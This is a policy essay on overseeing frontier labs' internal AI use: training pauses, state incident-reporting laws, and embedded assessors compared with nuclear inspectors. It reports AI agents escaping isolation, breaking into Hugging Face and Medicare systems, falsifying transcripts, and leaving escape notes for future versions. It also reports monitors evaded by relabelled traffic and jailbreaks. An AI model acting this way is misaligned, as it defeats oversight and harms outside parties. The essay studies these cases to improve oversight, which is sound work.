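Since the early 1990s, Britain has required offshore oil operators to have a safety case that a regulator accepts. The rule followed a fire on the Piper Alpha platform that killed 167 people. The Royal Air Force also had a safety case for its Nimrod aircraft, but one of the planes caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the writers of the safety case had missed the hazard, partly because everyone assumed that an aircraft with such a long record was safe anyway. An AI company whose staff already like a model could make the same mistake.

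Since September 2026, OpenAI has held that a safety case should come before a frontier training run. There is no finished model to test at that point, so the safety case has to rest on a forecast, the security of the weights and the isolation of the training system. It can show that the company is ready for a harmful model, though not that the model will be harmless. It is reasonable to demand proof of that readiness before a company creates weights that someone could steal.

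OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. Models in training have no live internet access, and the company monitors every internal use that involves tools. The first review is close to a permit for internal use, but OpenAI grants it itself, and nobody outside OpenAI has to agree. Its Safety Advisory Group "may" review a decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it.

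### The pauses of 2026

Developers have sometimes argued that they can't afford to stop using their best models. In 2026 they did so several times.

No law required OpenAI to withdraw the model behind the GitHub incident from staff use until it had improved the safeguards. The model had spent about an hour looking for a way out of its isolated environment, whereas earlier models had stopped trying. OpenAI concluded that approving or blocking single actions isn't enough for a model that works for so long, because each step can look harmless while the sequence leads to an unacceptable result. A permit for long-running agents should therefore require monitoring of whole tasks as well as approval of individual steps.

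OpenAI's partial training pause in the summer included shutting down a training service, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The company stopped more in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that reinforcement learning and internal use of the company's frontier models resumed on 1 October, which puts the start of the 11-day pause on 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident earlier, to 2 September.

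During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own defences. They found previously unknown flaws that let them escape from isolated environments and reach the internet, including one in Brotli, a widely used data-compression program. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found before it restarted, so the pause did more than delay the work. The pause also lasted one day longer than the ten-day hold that annawang proposes as a minimum, which makes it hard to argue that a developer could not tolerate such a hold on a single new model.

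But OpenAI decided for itself when the defences were good enough. It announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after the event. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had reported several weaknesses from an earlier review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two organisations hadn't verified the fixes.

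Anthropic delayed the start of its next model's main training by at least six weeks, from November to January, and postponed full internal use of another frontier model. Amodei said no incident had caused the training delay. The company moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, which suggests that the time was useful, though the total doesn't show how many were serious. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic also paused general releases of new advanced models, and that Amodei called the delays costly. The delays came in the same month as the company's stock-market debut, when it had good reason to impress investors with its speed.

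### Why voluntary pauses are not enough

A company can easily withdraw a promise to pause. Anthropic's safety policy used to commit it to stop developing more powerful models if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that commitment in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

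The new policy excludes close races, where the old promise would have mattered most. Anthropic's later delays were expensive, so the company is still sometimes willing to wait. But its chief executive still calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable", and the company describes its 14-day hold as an experiment. OpenAI has promised to slow or stop work on systems it can't make safe enough, but it also decides what is safe enough. Outsiders can't rely on either company to wait when a rival is about to overtake it.

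A binding federal rule would be hard to pass. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts at least 250 Democrats in the new House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so four Republicans would have to join all 56 Democrats. President Trump opposes binding AI rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat voted to override, 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives would also have to do so.

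Wiblin thinks narrower measures could win enough support, especially if Congress attached them to bills it has to pass anyway. One would make companies protect their weights against Chinese theft before they train more powerful models. This would in effect be a permit condition, and legislators who oppose slowing AI down could vote for it on national security grounds.

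## What must developers report about internal use, and is it enough?

Three states have passed laws that require developers to report on internal AI use, though Congress may never agree on a permit for it. Reporting is easier to legislate because it doesn't delay anyone's work. It also needs fewer of the conditions that the older controls rely on. Officials don't have to list a hazard in advance, because a developer can describe an unexpected event after it happens. Nobody has to count copies of a file, and a developer can report what an agent did on another company's server as easily as what it did on the developer's own.

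For reporting to work, the duty to report has to start when a developer begins using a model internally, rather than when it releases the model. Developers and officials need a clear definition of an incident, and someone who can act on the report has to read it. The developer also has to notice the event, and OpenAI took about 54 days to notice that its agent had broken into the Medicare website.

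### What three states require

Of the three laws, only the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, was in force during 2026. It covers any "frontier developer" that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Some duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

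A large developer must publish and comply with a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that it gives the office in writing. Every frontier developer, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

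The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of this wording. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. That wording leaves much less room for a delay like OpenAI's 30 days in the Medicare case.

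New York's reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Developers report quarterly unless the office agrees to another schedule, and the office can add reporting requirements. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) points out that RAISE, unlike SB 53, covers only models developed or operated at least partly in New York. RAISE might therefore not cover a model that only a developer's California staff use.

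Illinois' governor signed the third law, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), on 6 July 2026, as Springfield Business Journal reported. It also sets a 72-hour deadline. Its main addition is a yearly independent audit of large developers from 2028, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first such requirement in the country. The auditor may read unredacted documents and must have no financial interest in the developer. The audit covers compliance with the Act's section on frameworks and internal-use summaries. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so an auditor wouldn't necessarily check whether the developer had reported every incident it should have.

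| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Incident reports January 2027, according to the technology supplier Carahsoft; frameworks and audits January 2028 |
| Who receives internal-use summaries | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
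| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| What the public sees | Framework, yearly anonymised incident data | The same | The same, plus a redacted audit report |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

New York and Illinois also require large developers to register and name people whom officials can contact. The requirement applies to anyone who develops or operates a frontier model in the state, even if they never release it. This partly solves a problem Kwon and Casper raised, that officials may not know whom to ask.

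The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. The same company could face a fine of up to €15 million under the EU AI Act.

The revenue test is also a strange way to decide who must report on internal use. A well-funded start-up that used its model only for its own research might have hardly any revenue, and so no duty to send internal-use summaries, however dangerous the model was. It would still have to report incidents, but the fines for not reporting them apply only to large developers. A test based on spending on computing power would cover such a company.

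### When is internal use "extensive"?

All three laws require a large developer's framework to describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". None of the laws defines "extensively". Ten researchers running 1,200 agents might qualify if the word refers to computing power, but might not if it refers to the number of staff. Neither measure would cover a single agent with permission to change the next model's training code.

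This gap is narrower than it looks, because the word applies only to the review, while the quarterly summaries and incident reports cover any amount of internal use. But only the review is supposed to happen when the company decides to use the model, and internal use can spread without any clear decision.

Even with quarterly summaries, the state office could first learn about a model from the news. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for 42 days before announcing it. If summaries are due every 91 days and internal use starts at a random point in the cycle, there is a 54% chance that none falls due during those 42 days (1 − 42/91).

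A developer could define "extensively" in its own framework, which it would then have to follow, or New York's office could write one definition for all developers. The best definition would use facts an inspector can check, such as whether more than a set number of agents run at once, or whether any agent can reach the open internet or edit training code.

### Would the Hugging Face break-in count as an incident?

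According to Transformer, Mackenzie Arnold, who works on AI law, called the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents possibly the most striking AI security incident so far. But he said it "seemingly" wouldn't be reportable under any of the three laws.

The laws define a critical safety incident in almost the same words. It has to be one of four things:

- **Weights:** someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
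- **Catastrophe:** a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- **Loss of control:** the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception:** a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit the behaviour.

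Nobody died or was hurt at Hugging Face, which rules out the categories for weights and loss of control. A catastrophic risk means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision and evaded their developer's control, which is conduct of the kind the definition names, but there is no sign that the damage came near $1 billion. A lawyer could argue that smaller harm is enough, because the definition of an incident doesn't repeat these figures. That argument is weak, because the break-in was not a catastrophe.

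The deception category doesn't require harm, so it is the most likely to apply. The exception for tests may not help OpenAI, because the company designed the test to measure hacking, not to see whether agents would deceive it. An attack on a real company is also decent evidence of increased risk. It is less clear whether the agents used "deceptive techniques", because an agent can escape from a test unnoticed, as these did, without deceiving anyone. If the logs showed that agents had disguised their activity or fed false information to a monitor, the break-in would probably have been reportable.

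Arnold is therefore probably right about three of the four categories. The answer for the fourth could depend on the evidence about deception, but a developer shouldn't have to settle that question before it knows whether to report an attack on another company.

Another case Transformer mentions fits the deception category better. Reuters reported that an OpenAI model used internally left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could escape the company's constraints. These notes could be reportable even though they harmed nobody, while a successful attack on another company might not be.

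The Medicare breach probably wouldn't have been reportable either, because it injured no one and caused limited damage. None of the three laws requires a developer to tell the owner of a system its agent broke into, even if the breach is reportable. California officials may forward a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the list doesn't include foreign governments or private companies.

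### What laboratories and reactors report when nobody is hurt

A US laboratory that discovers the theft or loss of a listed pathogen must notify federal officials immediately, even if it later recovers the material. It must also immediately report a release that exposes a worker or gets past the main containment barriers, whether or not anyone falls ill, and follow up with a written report within seven days.

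Under the state AI laws, the theft of a frontier model's weights isn't a critical safety incident until it leads to death or injury. This may be the worst gap in the definition, because a warning is most useful before the thief has done anything with the weights. SB 53's whistleblower protections use a slightly wider definition, which also includes thefts that lead to property damage.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long required operators of power reactors to report many events that hurt nobody. These include certain emergency shutdowns, serious damage to a barrier that contains radioactive material, and faults that could have stopped a safety system from working. Operators had to report the most urgent events within an hour and others within four or eight hours, and then usually submit a written analysis within 60 days. The Commission publishes most of these reports, so engineers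 at other plants can check whether their own have the same fault. For an AI developer, the equivalent of a damaged barrier would be an agent that escapes its isolated environment, whether or not it reaches anyone else's computer.

New York legislators originally passed something closer to this. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes an earlier version that covered the theft or escape of weights, a model acting on its own without a user's request, and the critical failure of technical or administrative controls. An event counted even if nobody was hurt, provided it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have qualified, because OpenAI's isolation failed. California's bill also became weaker in the legislature. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded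 amendments that limited some kinds of incident to those that result in harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

A broad definition could produce more reports than officials can review. Agents routinely run into blocked websites and refused permissions, and most of these events are insignificant. Reactor rules avoid this problem by naming particular events and giving more time to report the less urgent ones. AI rules could do the same. A developer might have 72 hours to report that an agent had entered somebody else's system or that model weights had left the company. Its quarterly summary might include the number of serious but unsuccessful attempts.

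### What should a risk report contain?

The state laws let the developer decide almost everything that goes into the quarterly summaries. Maheshwari and colleagues propose a single standard for risk reports that would satisfy California, New York and Europe's Code of Practice. In their analysis, serious harm requires three risk factors together and at least one of two sources of threat, such as a malicious insider. The developer would report specific indicators for each of the six combinations of factor and source.

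They recommend a new report for each substantially more capable or riskier model, which should argue that internal use is safe. Reporting on each such model would cover those like Mythos Preview that can come and go between quarterly deadlines. Including the argument would make the report similar to a safety case, although no official would have to accept it.

To save work, developers could generally report only on their most capable or riskiest internal model. This is reasonable if the same safeguards protect the others, but the developer decides which model is riskiest. A helpful-only version of an older model may be more dangerous if misused than a newer model with its safeguards on. Even a short list of the omitted models, with their safeguards and permissions, would let officials question the developer's choice.

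In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, published *Trust but Verify*, a study of SB 53 (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). It describes the law as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and government bodies check the companies' claims. The study judges the law a critical first step, mainly because the reports made under it should produce evidence for later policy. In the year after the law passed, some previously hypothetical risks were documented, including models that found unknown software flaws and got into outside databases.

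The study also concludes that California must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. This follows from its view that the law exists to collect evidence. A definition that leaves out most of the year's break-ins defeats much of that purpose. One of the study's writers has since joined the California office that receives the reports, and another has joined Anthropic.

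### Can officials act on what they read?

In July, Transformer reported that a single AI science advisor at California's Office of Emergency Services was responsible for reviewing the risk assessments. If an assessment was alarming, the advisor could alert the Attorney General, but not even the governor could make the company stop.

The Attorney General can seek a penalty if a developer breaks its own framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. But a dangerous practice breaks neither rule if the developer's framework allows it and the developer reports it honestly.

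A panel of experts appointed by California's governor proposed on 18 November 2026 to widen the range of reportable incidents and cut the 15-day deadline to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) adds that the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

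The shutdown power is the most important of these proposals for reporting, because it would let officials act on an urgent report. The computing figure would also help, because officials could compare it with the developer's total computing power and track it from quarter to quarter, which is much harder to do with a written summary. These are only recommendations, though the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority.

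In the same week, California's Attorney General sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. The state can therefore act without the new powers, but lawsuits usually come after the damage is done.

### Should the public see the reports?

All three laws exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from public-records requests. California's legislature explained that the information "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". This concern is serious because a report on how an agent escaped could show attackers where the weakness is before the developer has fixed it. A summary of internal use may also describe research methods that would help a competitor.

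Confidentiality can also make companies more candid, because a company that expects journalists and investors to read its doubts has a reason to write down fewer of them. Anthropic, for example, admitted more doubt about how much AI had sped up its research in the confidential version of its August risk report than in the public one.

The same example shows the drawback of secrecy, because the public got the more confident version. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which sponsored SB 53, told Transformer that outsiders have no way to know what companies put in their reports. An earlier version of the bill would have made the internal-use reports public, but legislators dropped this after companies fiercely opposed it. Secrecy also stops other developers from learning about a flaw that their own systems may share. The yearly anonymised reports won't help much, because there are so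 few frontier developers that officials may have to remove the useful details to avoid identifying one.

Publication alone wouldn't be enough either. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that transparency can't replace stronger rules. This is right about dangers that companies would willingly disclose and carry on with, but less persuasive about mistakes that a company would be embarrassed to repeat in public.

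Aviation shows that candour doesn't require keeping the whole event secret. American pilots can report their mistakes in confidence to NASA, and regulators generally don't penalise them for unintentional violations they report promptly. NASA removes identifying details and publishes many of the accounts so that other pilots can learn about the hazards.

An AI law could similarly require a full confidential report immediately and a short public account once the developer has fixed the flaw. The public account would be due within 90 days unless officials agreed that publication was still dangerous, and developers could leave out security details and staff names. OpenAI published its account of the GitHub incident at least ten weeks later, without a legal deadline, so 90 days should be manageable.

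## Can outsiders working inside the company check what reports cannot show?

A report can contain only what a developer has noticed and decided to write down. Operators of American nuclear plants file reports too, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also stations at least two of its own employees at each plant as full-time resident inspectors. The operator must give them free office space.

### What a resident inspector can do

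Federal rules give inspectors immediate access to the plant, equivalent to a regular employee's, once they have identified themselves and passed the usual security and radiation checks. The operator must also make sure that nobody tells others an inspector has arrived, unless the inspector asks them to. An inspector can therefore walk into the control room at night, watch a test of a backup pump, or compare maintenance records with the equipment itself.

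Resident inspectors report what they find but don't normally order a shutdown themselves. The Commission grades each finding from green to red by its importance for safety. After a green finding, the operator has to fix the problem. More serious findings lead to extra inspections, and the Commission can fine the operator or order it to shut the reactor down. The Commission publishes most inspection reports.

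Inspectors on site can still miss things, so they need time and expertise as well as access. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to contain the pressure. The hole had been growing for years while resident inspectors worked at the plant. A review by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission concluded that its own staff had failed to put together information they already had.

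### Why occasional visits are not enough

An embedded assessor is an independent evaluator who works inside an AI company with access to its internal systems and staff. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that this access should be continuous. The paper, published on 21 September by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, points out that developers keep changing their models, tools and monitoring, so an assessor's findings soon go out of date. UK AISI calls independent tests a "snapshot" and considers the science too immature for such tests to certify that a system is safe.

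Suppose assessors come for three weeks every quarter and are away for the other 70 of its 91 days. If a model is used internally for 42 days before its announcement, as Mythos Preview was, and that period starts at a random point in the cycle, there is a 31% chance ((70 − 42)/91) that it falls entirely within one absence. A flaw that appears just after the assessors leave could last ten weeks before they have a chance to find it.

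Some warning signs are visible only during part of a model's training. Charnock and colleagues cite research on OpenAI's o3, which wrote that it might be in a test more often as one stage of training progressed, rising from 2% of cases to over 20%. A model may later stop writing this and still behave differently in tests. An assessor who saw only the finished model might then find nothing odd, while one who had followed the training could compare checkpoints. Apollo Research (2026) therefore argues that evaluators need access to a model's internal computations as well as its answers.

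### What the first assessors found

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents. The system covered traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Changing one setting removed the label, so the traffic could escape monitoring. The system also missed subagents, which an agent starts to do part of a task. Anthropic fixed that bug within 24 hours. Simple jailbreaks, messages designed to get round a model's rules, reliably worked against the monitoring models, even when METR had warned those models about the attack.

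METR called the labelling flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic didn't know about the flaw, so it could hardly have described it in a quarterly summary.

OpenAI had reported that monitoring missed less than 0.1% of its agents' traffic. At a company with a million agent runs a day, that rate could still leave up to 1,000 runs unmonitored each day. According to Charnock and colleagues, the monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on the hacking tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

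METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating that incident, instead of the planned two. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, using AI analysis that cost roughly $400,000. They couldn't query the model involved, and they estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts, they found that agents had used techniques to falsify the record of their commands and the results. Someone relying on those transcripts could have reported, in good faith, things that never happened. The falsified records also make the break-in more likely to count as a "deception" incident under the state laws.

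In a separate pilot from 21 July to 11 August, the two organisations each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring system. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who used company devices that never left the building. They found the flaw that could have hidden hundreds of actions and a way for coding agents to bypass security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary, and the researchers could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

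### Seven questions to settle before assessors arrive

Charnock and colleagues identify seven design questions and recommend an answer to each:

| Question | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| What do assessors examine? | At least the monitoring of agents, their security controls and permissions, and model alignment |
| How do they gather information? | Through systems, staff and documents, with the same access as the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers |
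| How long do they stay? | Continuously |
| When do they investigate? | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Terms agreed in advance on access, security, independence and legal protection |
| What does the public learn? | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears about serious problems? | A named senior employee, then the board or another oversight body |

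Assessors would check whether monitors cover the most important activity, recognise harmful behaviour and alert someone in time to stop it. They would also check whether a model's written reasoning is still a useful guide to its behaviour. METR found that monitors caught 80% of bad behaviour on average when they could read the agent's reasoning, compared with 52% when they couldn't.

Assessors could test permissions by telling a capable model to try to escape from its isolated environment, and by checking whether agents can get passwords or computing power that their tasks don't require. Charnock and colleagues knew of no earlier assessment of this kind, so they were unsure how it would work in practice.

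Alignment is the hardest of the three to assess. Assessors could test checkpoints during training and sample the training tasks to see whether any reward cheating. They could also ask researchers whether they expect today's methods to work in three, six and twelve months.

The developer could ask for redactions to protect sensitive information, but not to hide an unfavourable finding. Assessors would have the final say over the text and would state whether any redaction affected their conclusions. The developer would then publish which recommendations it accepted, when it would carry them out, and why it rejected the others.

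Companies worry that assessors will take secrets to a competitor. Requiring assessors to wait before joining a competitor would help, and some senior US bank examiners already have to wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. Assessors who stay for years may also become too friendly with the company's staff. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long limited how many years a resident inspector can spend at one plant, but AI evaluation organisations may have too few experts to rotate them.

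The recommendation on serious problems is the weakest, because board members may depend on the same commercial success as the managers who ignored a warning. Charnock and colleagues want assessors to be able to go to the government eventually, but acknowledge this may be hard to arrange while assessments are voluntary.

### Testing what the company claims

Apollo Research takes a developer's safety claim and tests whether the evidence supports it, as a reviewer of a safety case would. If a company claims that its model doesn't resist being shut down and cites a good test score, the score could mean that the claim is true, or that the company trained the model to pass that test. John Steidley of Palisade Research, quoted in TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, says that an assessor needs the training data to tell the difference. Apollo therefore asks for the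 same access as an employee, including to records that a developer might prefer to hide.

Testing a specific claim is more likely to produce a definite answer than a general look around the company, and it makes the claim harder for the developer to change later. But assessors who only test claims may miss problems that no claim covers. METR found by attacking Anthropic's system that agents could relabel their own traffic, and nobody at Anthropic had claimed they couldn't. Assessors should have time both to test claims and to look for other problems.

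### From pledges to contracts

On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting an outside review team with ongoing access. The team would have desks, company laptops and permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to follow Anthropic in expanding outside evaluators' access, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

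Six days later, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first partner. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes testing models and their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. It also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings.

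Cadena 3's *Evaluadores de IA embebidos* reports that Anthropic's choice of Accenture drew criticism and some mockery from people who doubted that a consulting firm was qualified. Accenture's independence is at least as big a concern. Anthropic pays it directly, and it makes money by helping businesses use AI, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with developers. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that Anthropic wants state or pooled funding in the long term. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with METR and other non-profits, which would use their own money.

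On 29 September, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for outside auditors. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". Illinois will require yearly audits, but these are much narrower than having outsiders permanently inside the company.

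### What OpenAI agreed to in November

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that the company linked them to its commitments under the accord. Each organisation has a different task:

- **Apollo Research** will test its four claims about whether models secretly work against OpenAI.
- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. A second assessment, of monitoring, has only preliminary agreement.
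- **Transluce** will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training.
- **Goodfire** will analyse what happens inside models during training.

Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so thezvi considers Goodfire's role close to contract work. METR has more freedom and will set its own priorities within the agreed access and resources.

The terms for Apollo are the best documented. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They can examine relevant code and training data, see the reasoning and rewards recorded during training, and query intermediate checkpoints. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that this access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but not because the information is unfavourable.

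Apollo may speak only to employees OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest names. The assessors must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them.

Apollo will publish two reports, one on whether training rewards subversive behaviour and another on testing, internal use and detection. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

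Critics argue that this is far less than the "employee-like access" Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that only two of the assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees. None of them could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

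The critics are right about the promise, since a real employee can ask a colleague why an alarm went off without agreeing the topic beforehand. But the November terms are better than those of the summer pilot. Apollo has four months instead of three weeks, and it can tell readers when a redaction weakens a conclusion. thezvi welcomes the programme for similar reasons but warns that OpenAI may be retreating from the larger pledge.

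### How the terms compare with a nuclear inspector's

| | Resident nuclear inspector | Embedded AI assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Right of entry | Federal rules | A contract with the developer |
| Pay | The government, largely from fees that operators must pay | Varies: Anthropic pays Accenture, while METR takes no payment for evaluations |
| Publication | The Commission publishes most reports | At OpenAI, Apollo publishes after redactions |
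| Power to stop work | The Commission can order a shutdown | None; the developer decides |

The right of entry is the most important difference. A nuclear operator that dislikes a report must still let the inspectors back in, whereas an AI company can let an assessor's contract expire and hire someone else. Assessors know this, so even honest ones have a reason to avoid a dispute over a borderline finding.

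The nuclear industry also pays for most of its own supervision, so company funding isn't necessarily a problem. A plant operator can't choose its inspectors or withhold the fee after a bad report. The pooled funding that Anthropic wants could work the same way if every developer had to contribute and someone else chose the assessors.

Neither a nuclear inspector nor an AI assessor usually has personal authority to stop work, but the nuclear inspector can report to an agency that does. Meat inspection is stricter. Charnock and colleagues note that American slaughterhouses can't slaughter animals for food unless a federal inspector is present, so production stops if the inspector is absent. Requiring an inspector for every use of an internal model would be excessive, but it would make more sense for the riskiest work, such as removing a model's safeguards for a hacking test.

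### What staff can tell outsiders

Employees often know about a problem before any assessor does. Nuclear operators are not allowed to punish staff for raising safety concerns with the Commission, and a worried engineer can talk to the resident inspector.

California's SB 53 protects a narrower group, employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a violation of the law's main requirements, or for reporting activities they reasonably believe pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, their managers, or a colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing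 evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

The list of people these employees can report to does not include outside assessors. This gap matters because of a dispute at OpenAI, which dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

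Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, but that he had never shared its intellectual property. In their letter, the researchers added that he had removed sensitive details before sharing material, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

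OpenAI says all three dismissed researchers broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. In its 9 October statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company cited "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers' letter described and denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. It did not say publicly what the breach was, saying that it generally keeps employment matters private.

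Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers. But those outsiders had not seen the evidence, and the researchers could only infer the company's motive. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. That had not happened about six weeks later, when OpenAI signed an agreement with METR, though he considers the access it gave assessors a retreat from Altman's promise.

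Even if SB 53 covered the researchers, it might not help them much. Warnings to managers could qualify for protection if they concerned a serious enough danger, but conversations with METR probably wouldn't qualify on their own.

Whoever is right, employees who saw three colleagues lose their jobs may now hesitate before answering an assessor's questions. OpenAI's list of approved staff makes clear who may talk, but it lets the company keep the employees most critical of it away from the assessors. A better agreement would let any employee speak to an assessor in confidence and forbid punishment for answering questions in good faith. It would also require the assessor to protect the company's secrets, so staff wouldn't have to guess which details they could mention.
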